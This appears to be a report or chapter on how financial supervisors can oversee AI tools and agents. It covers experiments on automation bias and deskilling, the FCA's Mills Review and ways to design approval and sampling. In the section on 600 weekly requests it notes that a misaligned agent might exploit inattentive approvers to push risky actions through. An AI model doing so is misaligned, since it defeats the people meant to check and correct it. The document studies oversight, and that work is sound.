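Reviewers cannot recognise some wrong outputs from a single case. *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, an article in the human resources magazine HCAMag, reports a University of Washington experiment in which participants chose three of five job candidates to interview. Four of the candidates had equal credentials, and details such as their names signalled their race. The researchers simulated AI recommendations with no bias, moderate bias or severe bias, and participants' choices mirrored the bias.

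The candidates were equally good, so participants had no evidence that any one recommendation was wrong. The bias was visible only across many choices. An official who reviews proposed bank directors one at a time could likewise miss a tool's bias against foreign candidates, even if she reads each file carefully.

### Rejecting right outputs

Restaurant inspectors in one US city had the opposite problem. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot there in early 2016. An earlier draft, *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (2019), identifies the city as Boston. For about eight weeks, inspectors received lists that mixed their own top choices with those of two algorithms. One algorithm averaged the violations found in each restaurant's past inspections. The other was a machine-learning model that also used data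 from the review site Yelp. The department put the restaurants in random order and asked inspectors to work down the list, but in practice they could depart from it.

The algorithms found worse restaurants than the inspectors did. On a scale that weights violations by severity, restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8 points, and the algorithms' choices averaged about five points more. The algorithm that used a simple average did roughly as well as the machine-learning model, though the pilot was too small to rule out a sizeable difference. Even so, inspectors visited 58% of the restaurants that they alone had ranked in the top 20, and fewer than 30% of those that only one of the algorithms had ranked there.

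Inspectors most often gave distance as the reason for their choices, but an algorithm's list often included a restaurant closer than the next one they drove to. Glaeser and colleagues also found little sign that inspectors were choosing more overdue inspections or more serious violations. Dislike of algorithms is an unlikely explanation, because the department had said only that it used data to add names to the list. Inspectors may have trusted their own rules of thumb. The restaurants they prioritised had been open for an average of 7.3 years, compared with 1.7 and 3.2 years for the algorithms' choices.

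In the published version of the study, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) accept that inspectors overrode the rankings partly to serve the department's other objectives, but still found no improvement in outcomes. The size of the lost benefit is uncertain because nobody knows what inspectors would have found at the recommended restaurants they skipped.

The tax inspectors in Senegal also neglected cases that a formula had selected, but they uncovered more evasion in the cases they chose themselves. An authority with a high override rate should therefore check whether the staff or the tool was right before it blames the staff. Staff may also ignore a tool altogether. One US inspection department told Glaeser and colleagues that 39% of its 36 inspectors never used its algorithm's recommendations.

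### Following advice that fits a prejudice

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested whether people accept advice selectively. In the experiment with 904 citizens, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person.

The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, relying partly on a risk-scoring algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and the alertness may not last.

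In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) showed Dutch police officers a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers were more likely to trust and follow recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations had no effect on their trust. Such officers might correct a faulty system when their intuition is sound, but they would also resist a fair system that contradicted a prejudice.

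The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied professionals who oversaw a tool they knew might discriminate (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay. The researchers trained machine-learning models to predict how well each person would do.

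In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each looked at 12 pairs of people and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well one of the people they chose had performed. A third chose without a model's help. The rest saw grades from either a "fair" model, which ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" model, which used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had.

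The professionals rejected a lot of useful advice. Even when a model graded one candidate two points above the other, they chose that candidate only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model, whichever one they had, but those with a model earned no more than those without.

The advice still influenced them. Professionals working alone tended to favour women. The fair model removed that tendency, while the generic model turned it into a preference for men. This happened even though the researchers had warned that relying on the generic model could lead to discrimination. The fair model did not remove bias by nationality.

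The Centre's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this, but participants earned money for choosing good performers, not for treating candidates equally, so a professional who followed the generic model was doing what the payment rewarded. A supervisor's legal duty to treat people equally might make her more careful.

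The experiment gives less support to the idea that people use AI advice to indulge their prejudices. Participants' own preferences affected their choices just as much without a model as with one. Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the generic model more often when it shared their preferences. But a manager who favours men will often agree with a model that favours men, even if she never looks at its grades. An authority can distinguish agreement from reliance only if it knows what the reviewer would have decided without the tool.

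Prejudice is a particular danger when the tool has learned from the reviewers' own past decisions, because its mistakes will then look right to those reviewers.

### Why review can lower accuracy

Reviewers who accept some wrong outputs and reject some right ones can leave an authority with worse results than the tool alone would have produced. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combining them improved results when people were better than the AI, but made results worse when the AI was better.

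Arithmetic helps explain the pattern. Suppose a reviewer catches and corrects half of a tool's wrong outputs but also changes 10% of its right ones to wrong ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases.

| Tool's accuracy alone | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 60 | 74% |
| 90% | 50 | 90 | 86% |
| 98% | 10 | 98 | 89.2% |

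The reviewer is equally skilled in each row. She makes the weak tool's results much more accurate and the strong tools' results less accurate, because a strong tool gives her few mistakes to correct and many right answers to spoil. If *a* is the tool's accuracy, *c* the share of wrong outputs she corrects and *f* the share of right outputs she spoils, review raises accuracy only when *c*(1 − *a*) is greater than *fa*. She must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong output as to spoil a right one if the tool is right 90% of the time, and more than 49 times as likely if it is right 98% of the time.

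A supervisor should not weigh all mistakes equally, as accuracy does. Suppose that, in the middle row, the 50 outputs the reviewers corrected were missed breaches and the 90 they spoiled led to unnecessary visits. Review is then worthwhile if a missed breach does more than 1.8 times as much harm as an unnecessary visit, leaving aside the reviewers' time.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) infers from Vaccaro and colleagues' results that better models may lead to worse outcomes. The results do not show this, because they compare the human and the AI together with whichever of them does better alone. In the table, accuracy after review keeps rising as the tool improves, even while review does more damage. Outcomes could get worse if a small improvement persuaded reviewers to stop checking. For example, an unchecked tool that was right 65% of the time would do worse than the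 60% tool with this reviewer.

Wilson and colleagues also point out that the losses in the pooled experiments came from decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. This suggests that supervisors may benefit more from AI when they draft a report than when they grade a finding. But grading is often part of drafting, since describing a weakness as "serious" is already a way of grading it.

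The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled are now old by the standards of AI. A successor, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), uses AI agents to find new studies, extract their results and add them to the pool, following a preregistered protocol. By October 2026, the average performance gap between humans and AI working together and the better of the two alone was 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

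The problem therefore persists, but the two intervals overlap too much to show that it has grown. The average also covers many tasks and systems, so it does not describe what a trained official would do with one of today's strongest models. If such a model is much more accurate than the official at a particular task, the arithmetic suggests that she will need to be very selective about what she corrects.

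### Losing the skill to check

People who check a machine's work instead of doing it themselves may gradually lose the ability to do the work or to check it. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examines colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% in the three months after. This was not a randomised trial, so differences between patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall.

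Beginners may never acquire the skill. *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did better while they had it, but in a later exam without it they scored 17% lower than students who had practised without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

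Bank supervision differs from both tasks, and neither study shows how quickly a supervisor's judgement would decline. The students' results are more worrying for an authority that recruits graduates, because junior supervisors have traditionally learned to recognise a weak loan file by reading many of them. If software does that reading, the authority may have too few capable reviewers in ten years, even if it has enough today.

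A reviewer can also lose awareness of the case while keeping her skills. Wilson and colleagues discuss older research on automated control systems, whose operators could lose awareness of the situation when information went to the machine instead of to them. A supervisor who reads only summaries will know less about the bank she is assessing, though she may still know how to assess it.

An authority may not notice when its officials become less able to oversee a system. Bauer argues that this ability is invisible in the output and decays precisely when the system is good. As long as the system is right, an official who could have caught a mistake will sign the same letter as one who could not. Bauer assumes the decay and did not measure it.

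Some loss of skill is acceptable. Few people would object if supervisors could no longer translate a questionnaire without software. The loss is harder to accept when the authority has assigned the official to catch the tool's mistakes, or expects her to take over if the tool fails.

### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the researcher Ben Green used this kind of evidence to argue against rules requiring human oversight. He objected that the rules assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests they often cannot. In a passage quoted by Wilson and colleagues, he concluded that the rules "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

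For example, a team in a supervisory authority might propose a screening tool that misses many breaches. The team adds an official to review the tool's output instead of improving the tool, and the board approves because a person makes the final decision. The official catches few of the mistakes, and when a firm collapses, the authority blames her. Without the official, the team would have had to defend the tool's own performance.

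Wilson and colleagues call the practice of including a person in name only "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They add that the limits of Article 22 of the GDPR can encourage organisations to do this. European guidance does not count token reviewers, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a reviewer was a token one.

One reply to Green is that reviewers have information the system lacks. Managers at inspection departments gave Glaeser and colleagues this reason for leaving the final choice to inspectors. One manager said that restaurants near a baseball stadium may need more inspections as the season approaches, because busy kitchens are more likely to neglect health procedures. In Dakar, officials did value the cheapest homes better than the algorithm did.

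In Boston, however, whatever the inspectors knew did not lead them to better choices. An authority that relies on this reply should therefore be able to say what information the reviewer will have that the tool did not. An official who has visited the bank and questioned its managers has such information, but one who reads only the tool's summary has less information about the file than the tool had.

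Another reply is that review has purposes besides accuracy. These include judging whether outputs are fair, spotting malicious manipulation and taking over when a system fails, according to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). The paper assesses oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that measure, a reviewer who makes many small decisions slightly worse could still be worth having if she prevents one wrongful licence withdrawal. Review can also ensure that someone considers a firm's defence and that a person with a mandate makes the contested choices, and the accuracy experiments measure neither.

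Both replies depend on the official reading the files. If she signs them unread, she contributes no knowledge and considers nobody's defence. Gaube and colleagues themselves warn that poorly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, and say that researchers do not yet understand what makes oversight effective.

Green is therefore right that an authority should not count the promise of human review in a tool's favour until it has evidence that reviewers catch the tool's mistakes. He proposed that agencies, before adopting an algorithm, justify its use and show that the proposed oversight works. His argument does not show that review is useless when an authority has other reasons for it.

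### From experiments to supervisors

None of these studies tested trained financial supervisors who had days to work on a real case, and it is unclear whether anyone has. The error rates in the experiments are therefore poor estimates of how often supervisors would miss a tool's mistakes. The kinds of failure are more likely than the rates to apply to supervisors, since they appeared among clinicians, police officers, recruiters and inspectors.

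Supervisors have some advantages over the people in these experiments. The recruiters and bankers saw six facts about each stranger, whereas a supervisor can open the source documents, question the bank and consult colleagues. She also has more time. A fit-and-proper assessment can take months, but that includes waiting for replies, so its length is a poor measure of how long anyone spends reading.

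In other ways, her position is worse. A restaurant inspector finds out during the visit whether the kitchen is dirty. A supervisor who wrongly accepts a low risk score may not find out for years, until the bank gets into trouble, and one who wrongly rejects a director may never learn that he would have done the job well. Without that feedback, she has little chance to learn when to trust the tool.

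Language models add to the uncertainty. The tools in Boston and in the Joint Research Centre's experiment produced ranks or grades. A language model can also give reasons and references, which an official can check against the file. But a well-written argument might equally persuade her that she does not need to check.

The Boston pilot probably applies best to supervision, because real inspectors were deciding which businesses to visit, as supervisors do when they plan their year. It is much weaker evidence about how an official would review a drafted finding or a proposed sanction.

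A trial on supervisors is feasible. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes a trial on peer reviewers, run during the actual selection of papers for ICML, a machine-learning conference. The researchers randomly assigned 1,008 reviewers to a conservative policy on the use of language models and 912 to a permissive one. They then compared the two groups' reviews of 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group, so differences between papers could not distort the result.

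An authority could similarly give the same recovery plan to two officials, one with the tool's draft assessment and one without. Senior colleagues would judge both officials' assessments, and the tool's own draft, without knowing which was which. Some drafts would have to contain serious mistakes so that the authority could see whether officials catch them.

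## Choosing the role the human plays

An authority that knows how often a tool is wrong, and how often its reviewers notice, still has to decide what those reviewers should do. For example, when the authority needs information from a firm, an official could write the request with help from software, approve a request that an AI agent has written, or let the agent send the request and look at the results later.

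The review *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) describes five roles a person can have when working with AI: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Further along this list, the AI does more of the work and the person moves from carrying out tasks to setting limits and monitoring results. Sheldon Mills, an executive director of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), led the review at the request of the FCA's board and published it in July.

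### Who proposes, who decides and who acts

The five roles come from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay defines an agent's autonomy as how far its developers have designed it to operate without its user's involvement, which is separate from how capable it is. An agent with only a calculator can be designed to run unattended, and a far more capable one can be designed to ask before every step. An authority can therefore buy a better model without giving its officials a smaller role.

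The names of the roles are ambiguous. Feng and colleagues always use them to describe the person. Mills usually does the same, but his summary says that "as a consultant, AI compares options and recommends, while the human decides", which makes the software the consultant. Later in the review, the consultant is the person, who gives guidance while the AI leads the work. An authority that adopted "the consultant level" could end up with either arrangement.

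The meaning of "approver" also varies. In Mills's summary, the AI prepares actions and a person authorises them. A few pages later, the AI may also initiate actions, and the person authorises only "key steps". Feng and colleagues give the approver even less to do. Their agent contacts her only when it is stuck, needs something such as a password, or reaches an action important enough to need her approval. Their observer can read the agent's logs and press an emergency off-switch, but cannot correct its course. Mills's observer also sets the limits within which the AI acts.

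An authority can avoid this confusion by writing down who proposes, who decides and who acts. The table gives one consistent reading of the roles for a case where complaints about a payments firm have doubled and the authority wants to see the firm's complaint records.

| Official's role | Who proposes the request | Who decides | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The official, who uses software to search and summarise | The official | The official |
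| Collaborator | The official and the agent, who divide up the work | The official, who can rewrite or take over any part | Both |
| Consultant | The agent, after asking the official what she wants to find out | The official on the points the agent raises, the agent on the rest | The agent |
| Approver | The agent, which drafts the complete request | The official on steps that need approval, the agent on the rest | The agent |
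| Observer | The agent | The agent, within limits that officials set in advance | The agent |

The difference between consultant and approver matters most to a supervisor. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent writing a report. At the consultant level, the agent might ask the user what the report needs to do. At the approver level, it chooses a format and asks the user to confirm. In the complaints case, a consultant would explain what worries her about the firm before any draft existed, while an approver would receive a finished request and check it for mistakes. The consultant role is safer when the request depends on judgement, because people often miss mistakes in a machine's finished output and an authority is legally expected to give its own reasons.

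Feng and colleagues recommend the approver level for work with many low-stakes decisions. For high-stakes work that needs expertise, they recommend making the person the operator.

### What Mills recommended, and what the FCA has decided

Mills recommended that the FCA consider developing its own AI "to the Consultant and Approver levels, not Observer". Supervisors would remain responsible for key decisions, overseeing the AI and dealing with firms. He imagined agents that triage firms' submissions, test the evidence in them against the FCA's expectations, write information requests and log open issues. At the consultant level, an agent might link evidence from several firms, suggest further enquiries and consult a supervisor on questions of judgement. At the approver level, it might prepare an information request or a supervisory action for a supervisor to approve.

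Parts of this plan are hard to reconcile with ruling out the observer role. An approver-level agent would also monitor firms continuously and escalate the unusual ones. A supervisor would see every case the agent escalated, but nobody would approve the agent's decision to leave the other firms alone. For those firms, the supervisor would at best be an observer, even though the authority called her an approver.

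Mills also wants the FCA to automate routine, lower-risk processes. He would keep human contact with firms, except when the FCA's agents communicate with firms' agents. If an FCA agent could get last month's complaint figures from a bank's agent without anyone's approval, that exchange would also be at the observer level. This may be harmless for a figure that the bank already reports. But it means that the limit Mills proposes applies only to important decisions, so the FCA would have to decide which exchanges count as important.

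The FCA was already moving in this direction. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, its chief executive, Rathi (2026), said in June 2026 that it was exploring agentic AI as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, where it receives a billion rows of data a day, and would use the technology alongside supervisory judgement. FCA chair Ashley Alder welcomed the Mills Review when the FCA published it the following month, but did not commit to any particular recommendation.

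By late October, the FCA had gone further and said it planned to become an "agentic regulator", automating more of its supervisory work and intervening faster when it found problems, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*. The FCA has therefore accepted Mills's general direction, but it is unclear whether it has accepted his limit.

### Whether a person should check every important output

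Mills wants human supervisors to take all decisions on intervention and enforcement. Marlene Amstad, the head of the Swiss supervisor FINMA, likewise wants a person in the loop for every significant intervention. On this view, a firm facing a serious measure is entitled to have its case considered by a person with the power to decide it.

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB consider human oversight of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. Instead, they want financial institutions to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as the institutions would have done before they used AI.

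According to the FSB's consultation report, one misconception that can weaken oversight is the belief that human involvement ensures it is effective. An agent can take hundreds of steps towards a goal and make a mistake in any of them, and real-time monitoring by people becomes impractical as institutions use more agents. Mills also cites research in which the length of software tasks that leading models could complete about half the time grew from roughly four minutes of human work in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. One approval may therefore cover work that would take a person more than a working day and that nobody monitored.

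The FCA emphasises responsibility for the whole process when it deals with firms. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (November 2026) sets out its expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports the FCA's reminder that regulatory obligations remain with the business and its senior managers when a firm uses agents.

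Part of this disagreement comes from the difference between banks and supervisors. The Bank of England and FSB executives were discussing financial institutions that use AI in their own business. Such an institution can often remedy a faulty output with an apology and a refund. A supervisor that restricts a firm is using public power, and it owes the firm a hearing before someone who is free to change the outcome. Making an executive answerable for the whole process does not provide that hearing, because the executive has not considered the firm's defence.

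But an official who considers the defence carefully sees only the case in front of her. If the triage agent stops escalating firms of a certain type, she cannot tell, because those files never reach her. For serious measures, an authority therefore needs someone who decides the case and someone who is accountable for the process that produced it.

The two views conflict more sharply over frequent steps of moderate importance, such as information requests and follow-up letters. Few of these are significant interventions in Amstad's sense, but together they take up a great deal of firms' time and affect which firms get into trouble. If officials must approve each one, they have less time to test whether the process works.

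### Approval without oversight

Approving every output may not satisfy either side, because an official who clicks "approve" without real judgement is in the loop but not overseeing the system. Baum and Laux compare required approval to a gate and the power to intervene to a switch, and argue that scales of automation can hide the difference. On one well-known scale, the computer acts at one level if a person approves, and at the next level it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. If the official is ill, a request waits for her return at the first level but goes out without her at the second. Public bodies already use the second arrangement among people. For example, a draft ECB decision stands unless the Governing Council objects. This can work well, provided someone has time to read the drafts.

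One official can both approve requests and oversee the agent that writes them, but Baum and Laux warn that these jobs can conflict. The approver is part of the process she is supposed to judge from outside, and she may want to keep the queue moving. They suggest adding someone independent to look at patterns across many cases, which the approver is badly placed to see.

### Six hundred requests and 120 hours

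Whether an approver can also be an overseer often depends on how much time they have. If an authority's agents prepare 600 information requests a week and its reviewers have a total of 120 hours to check them, the reviewers can spend an average of 12 minutes on each request.

A proper check takes 45 minutes. The reviewer has to open the firm's file, confirm the facts that prompted the request, see whether the firm has already supplied the information, and consider whether the request is excessive. Checking all 600 requests this way would take 450 hours. The reviewers have 120 hours, which is enough for 160 requests and leaves 440 without a proper check.

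If the authority's rules still require approval for every request, the reviewers will probably approve all 600 in about 12 minutes each. The records will show that a person approved every request, although nobody had time to check any of them properly. Feng and colleagues also warn that a misaligned agent, one whose goals conflict with its user's, might exploit inattentive approvers to get risky actions through.

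Hiring more people would help for a while. If each reviewer can spend 30 hours a week on checks, the authority needs 15 reviewers instead of four. But the agents could soon produce 1,200 requests a week at little extra cost, and the authority would then need 30 reviewers. Reviewers might also work faster if the agent displayed its evidence better, but for four reviewers to keep up, each check would have to take about a quarter of the time it takes now.

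The authority therefore has to change what it asks people to check. To compare the options, suppose that 30 of the 600 requests contain a serious fault, such as relying on another firm's data. Suppose also that a 45-minute check always finds these faults, although real reviewers would miss some.

### Checking a sample

If the reviewers choose 160 requests at random, they can expect to find eight of the 30 faulty ones. The other 22 will go out. Sampling therefore gives an individual firm little protection, but it lets the authority estimate how often the agent makes mistakes. Finding eight faulty requests among the 160 suggests that between about 3% and 9% of the week's requests are faulty. If the reviewers finish before anything goes out, the authority can also hold back the whole batch when they find too many faults.

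Most authorities would want to start with the requests that burden firms most. The reviewers could examine the 100 most burdensome. They could also examine a random 60 of the remaining 500, for the same reason that an authority needs some random inspections.

Another AI system could choose which requests people check. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that some members of the international organisation of securities regulators are experimenting with AI that assesses other AI. Suppose such a system flags 24 of the 30 faulty requests, along with 57 sound ones. Reviewers could check all 81 in about 61 hours and use the remaining time to check 79 of the others at random. About five faulty requests would go out, compared with 22 under random sampling.

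That result depends on the second system catching 80% of the faults. If both systems use the same language model, they may misread the same documents, and the second could miss most of the first one's mistakes. The random checks would eventually reveal this, but only after many faulty requests had gone out.

The law can also limit the use of sampling. If only an official with delegated power may issue requests that a firm is legally required to answer, the authority cannot let the agent send them unchecked, however good the sampled requests are.

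### Approving rules instead of cases

A large bank described by the FSB uses people differently. It monitors more than 80 million signals a day from payments and online banking, far more than any team could read. It built an agent that looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules for detecting them. The bank's fraud analysts review and approve every new rule before it takes effect.

The agent has helped create or update three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. Fraud losses fell by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year from the same period a year earlier, and the FSB says the agent contributed to the fall. Comparing two periods cannot show how much it contributed, since the fraudsters or the bank's other defences may also have changed. The FSB does not report how many proposed rules the analysts rejected, or how many legitimate payments the approved rules stopped.

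The Asian Banker describes this as the most hands-on kind of oversight, because a person approves every rule. But once the analysts have approved a rule, software can apply it to millions of payments that no person looks at. Baum and Laux argue more generally that whether a person is in the loop depends on which process one is describing. An authority that says its staff approve everything should therefore specify whether they approve rules or cases.

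A supervisor could use the same method for information requests. One rule might be to ask for the complaint log of any payments firm whose complaints rise by more than half in a quarter. Suppose 24 such rules produce 480 of the 600 weekly requests, and the other 120 are unusual. Examining a rule properly takes three hours, partly because reviewers test it on past data to see which firms it would have affected. Before the launch, the reviewers spend 72 hours on the first 24 rules. After that, their week might look like this:

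| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Examining four new or changed rules | 12 |
| Checking all 120 unusual requests | 90 |
| Checking 24 standard requests at random | 18 |
| Total | 120 |

The reviewers now properly check every request that doesn't fit a rule, and 456 standard requests go out under rules that people have examined. The main danger is that a mistake in a rule is repeated in every request sent under it. Each rule produces an average of 20 requests a week, so one bad rule could affect 20 firms before anyone noticed. However, such a mistake is easier to find than 20 unrelated ones, and the reviewers can correct it once for all the firms.

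Approving a rule can replace checks on individual requests only if the rule settles what the agent should do. A rule that tells the agent to write to firms "whose governance seems weak" leaves the judgement to the language model, so reviewers who approve it have decided very little about which firms will be contacted. They could test a draft rule by having two officials apply it separately to the same 50 firms. If the officials choose different firms, the rule is too vague to replace individual checks.

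Baum and colleagues argue for giving agents rules in advance, but explain why these rules are hard to write. A manager who delegates work to a colleague relies on shared understanding, and can ask whether the colleague sees why something matters. An experienced supervisor knows without being told not to send a small firm a forty-question request while it is dealing with a cyberattack. The authority cannot assume that an agent knows this, so someone has to anticipate the situation and include it in the rules.

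No one will foresee every case, so Baum and colleagues treat rules set in advance as an addition to case review. A firm also needs a way to reach an official who can withdraw a request that doesn't suit the firm's circumstances.

### Giving the agents less to do

The authority could instead limit the agents to 160 requests a week, so that reviewers could check every one. It would lose anything it might have learned from the other 440, but it should consider whether it needs them, because AI has made requests much less work to write but not necessarily less work to answer. If a firm spends ten hours on each reply, firms would spend 6,000 hours a week answering 600 requests. Mills warns that the FCA will need to adjust its thresholds as it monitors more, so that closer monitoring does not discourage innovation or reasonable risk-taking.

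A limit on the number of requests works best when a person chooses which ones to keep. If the agents rank their own requests and stop at 160, they have again made a decision that no person has checked. Officials could instead restrict the agents to particular subjects, such as complaints and late returns, and write requests about suspected misconduct themselves.

The FSB suggests several limits of this kind for financial institutions. Institutions can prohibit some actions and require approval for others, and they can restrict the data and systems an agent can reach until they are confident it uses them safely. Where agents handle money, the FSB suggests that people approve transactions above a certain value and that agents have no direct access to payment systems.

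Technical limits are more dependable than telling an agent to ask for approval first. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are important enough to need approval. An agent that cannot contact firms cannot send them a request that it has wrongly classified as minor.

For most supervisors, narrowing the agents' scope is the best place to start, because it keeps the work within what people can check while the authority learns how often the agents are wrong. The authority can then use rules to handle the requests that turn out to be routine. Sampling suits requests that do little harm when they are wrong, and the authority needs some random checks whichever option it chooses.

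### Deciding when to change the role

Feng and colleagues propose a test that could help an authority decide how much human involvement a task needs. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of the required accuracy, it tries again with a person who can approve or reject its actions, then with one who also gives guidance, and so on until it succeeds. An agent might be able to request complaint logs by itself but need guidance in cases of suspected money laundering.

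The test measures only the help the agent needs to be accurate. A person may still have to decide because the law requires it or because the decision involves contested values. The test also won't show whether approvers would stay attentive when handling 600 requests a week, unless the authority runs it at that volume.

Feng and colleagues also propose certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A certificate would need renewing whenever the agent's model, tools or working environment changed. Independent bodies would issue the certificates, but an authority could keep a similar record for its own agents. Without one, a technician might connect a request-writing agent to the authority's email system so that reviewers don't have to copy text. If the agent could then send requests by itself, the reviewers would have gone from approvers to observers without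 anyone deciding on the change.

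## Designing a review that can change the outcome

An official's approval is a meaningful check only if she could have refused. Suppose the authority's software drafts a measure against the small payments firm that left its alerts unread. The measure would stop the firm from taking new customers, and an official must approve it or send it back. Whether she can send it back in practice depends on what she knows, which papers she can see, how much time and power she has, and what would happen to her if she refused.

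### What a reviewer needs

Gaube and colleagues developed their framework from a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. They divide oversight into monitoring and intervention. To monitor a system, a reviewer must have the right information, notice the parts that matter and interpret them correctly. To intervene, she needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that would still help. The AI Act covers many of these conditions, but willingness less fully.

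The seminar group tested whether its framework was practical by applying it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The group did not measure whether the framework helps reviewers catch more errors, so the evidence for each condition has to come from elsewhere.

Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. An authority should therefore give the payments case to someone who knows payments firms, but should not assume that her experience will stop her from accepting a wrong suggestion.

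The reviewer needs access to the inspectors' notes, the alert log and the firm's full reply, as well as the software's summary of them. If these are stored in three systems and she can open only one, she cannot check the draft, however skilled she is.

The time available affects how much weight reviewers give to an AI system's advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate, saw an AI system's figure and then estimated again. On average they moved about halfway towards the AI's figure, and time pressure increased this shift. Moving halfway is sensible if the AI's advice is as good as the reviewer's own judgement, but a hurried reviewer has less chance to find out whether it is.

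The reviewing official also needs the legal power to refuse a draft, and a refusal must not count against her. Few authorities would openly punish a refusal, but it can still count against her if managers count closed files, because she may spend an afternoon finding a mistake and return the draft without closing the file. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. An authority can count a returned draft as finished work and extend the internal deadline. It can also check what happened to the last few officials who refused.

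### Recording a view first

One way to protect the official's judgement is to have her write it down before the software shows its recommendation. People often stay close to the first figure or opinion they see, a tendency psychologists call anchoring.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements about three defendants and judge how likely each was to be guilty. A supposed AI system also assessed the defendants, and in the third case its assessment contradicted the evidence. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it.

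Most of this advantage then disappeared. When the people who had judged first saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change their answer, only 43% chose the right one, compared with 34% of the group that saw the AI's assessment first. The difference was not statistically significant. Seeing the AI's assessment first helped when it was right. In that group, 63% judged both of the other cases correctly, compared with 35% of people who had not yet seen the AI's assessments.

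A trial with 70 doctors found no overall advantage in having either the AI or the doctor give a diagnosis first (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025, *From Tool to Teammate*). The trial used a version of GPT-4 designed to compare its diagnosis with the doctor's. Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, compared with 75% for doctors using ordinary references. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored about nine percentage points higher than the doctor-first group.

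The doctor's answers also influenced the AI. When it received them with the case, its own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. It had been instructed to analyse the case independently first, so an instruction is not enough. An authority that wants two separate opinions should keep the official's note out of the system until the software has produced its own assessment.

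The stronger reason for recording a view first is that it preserves evidence; these results give only weak support for doing it to make final decisions more accurate. The authority can see what the official would have decided alone, how often the tool changed her mind and, once it knows the right answers, whether those changes were improvements. In the payments case, her note would also show that she had reasons of her own before the software drafted any.

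How much extra time it takes to form a view before seeing the AI's depends on the task. The doctors who followed the instructions took about a minute and a half longer per case when they gave their view first, but they were reading short case descriptions. A supervisor may need hours to form a view of a bank. An authority can require this step for proposed restrictions and the grading of findings, and skip it for late returns.

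### Questions that make the reviewer stop

Asking for a view first is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they can continue. Buçinca and Malaya (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people and found that people accepted fewer wrong AI suggestions than when they were simply shown explanations. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

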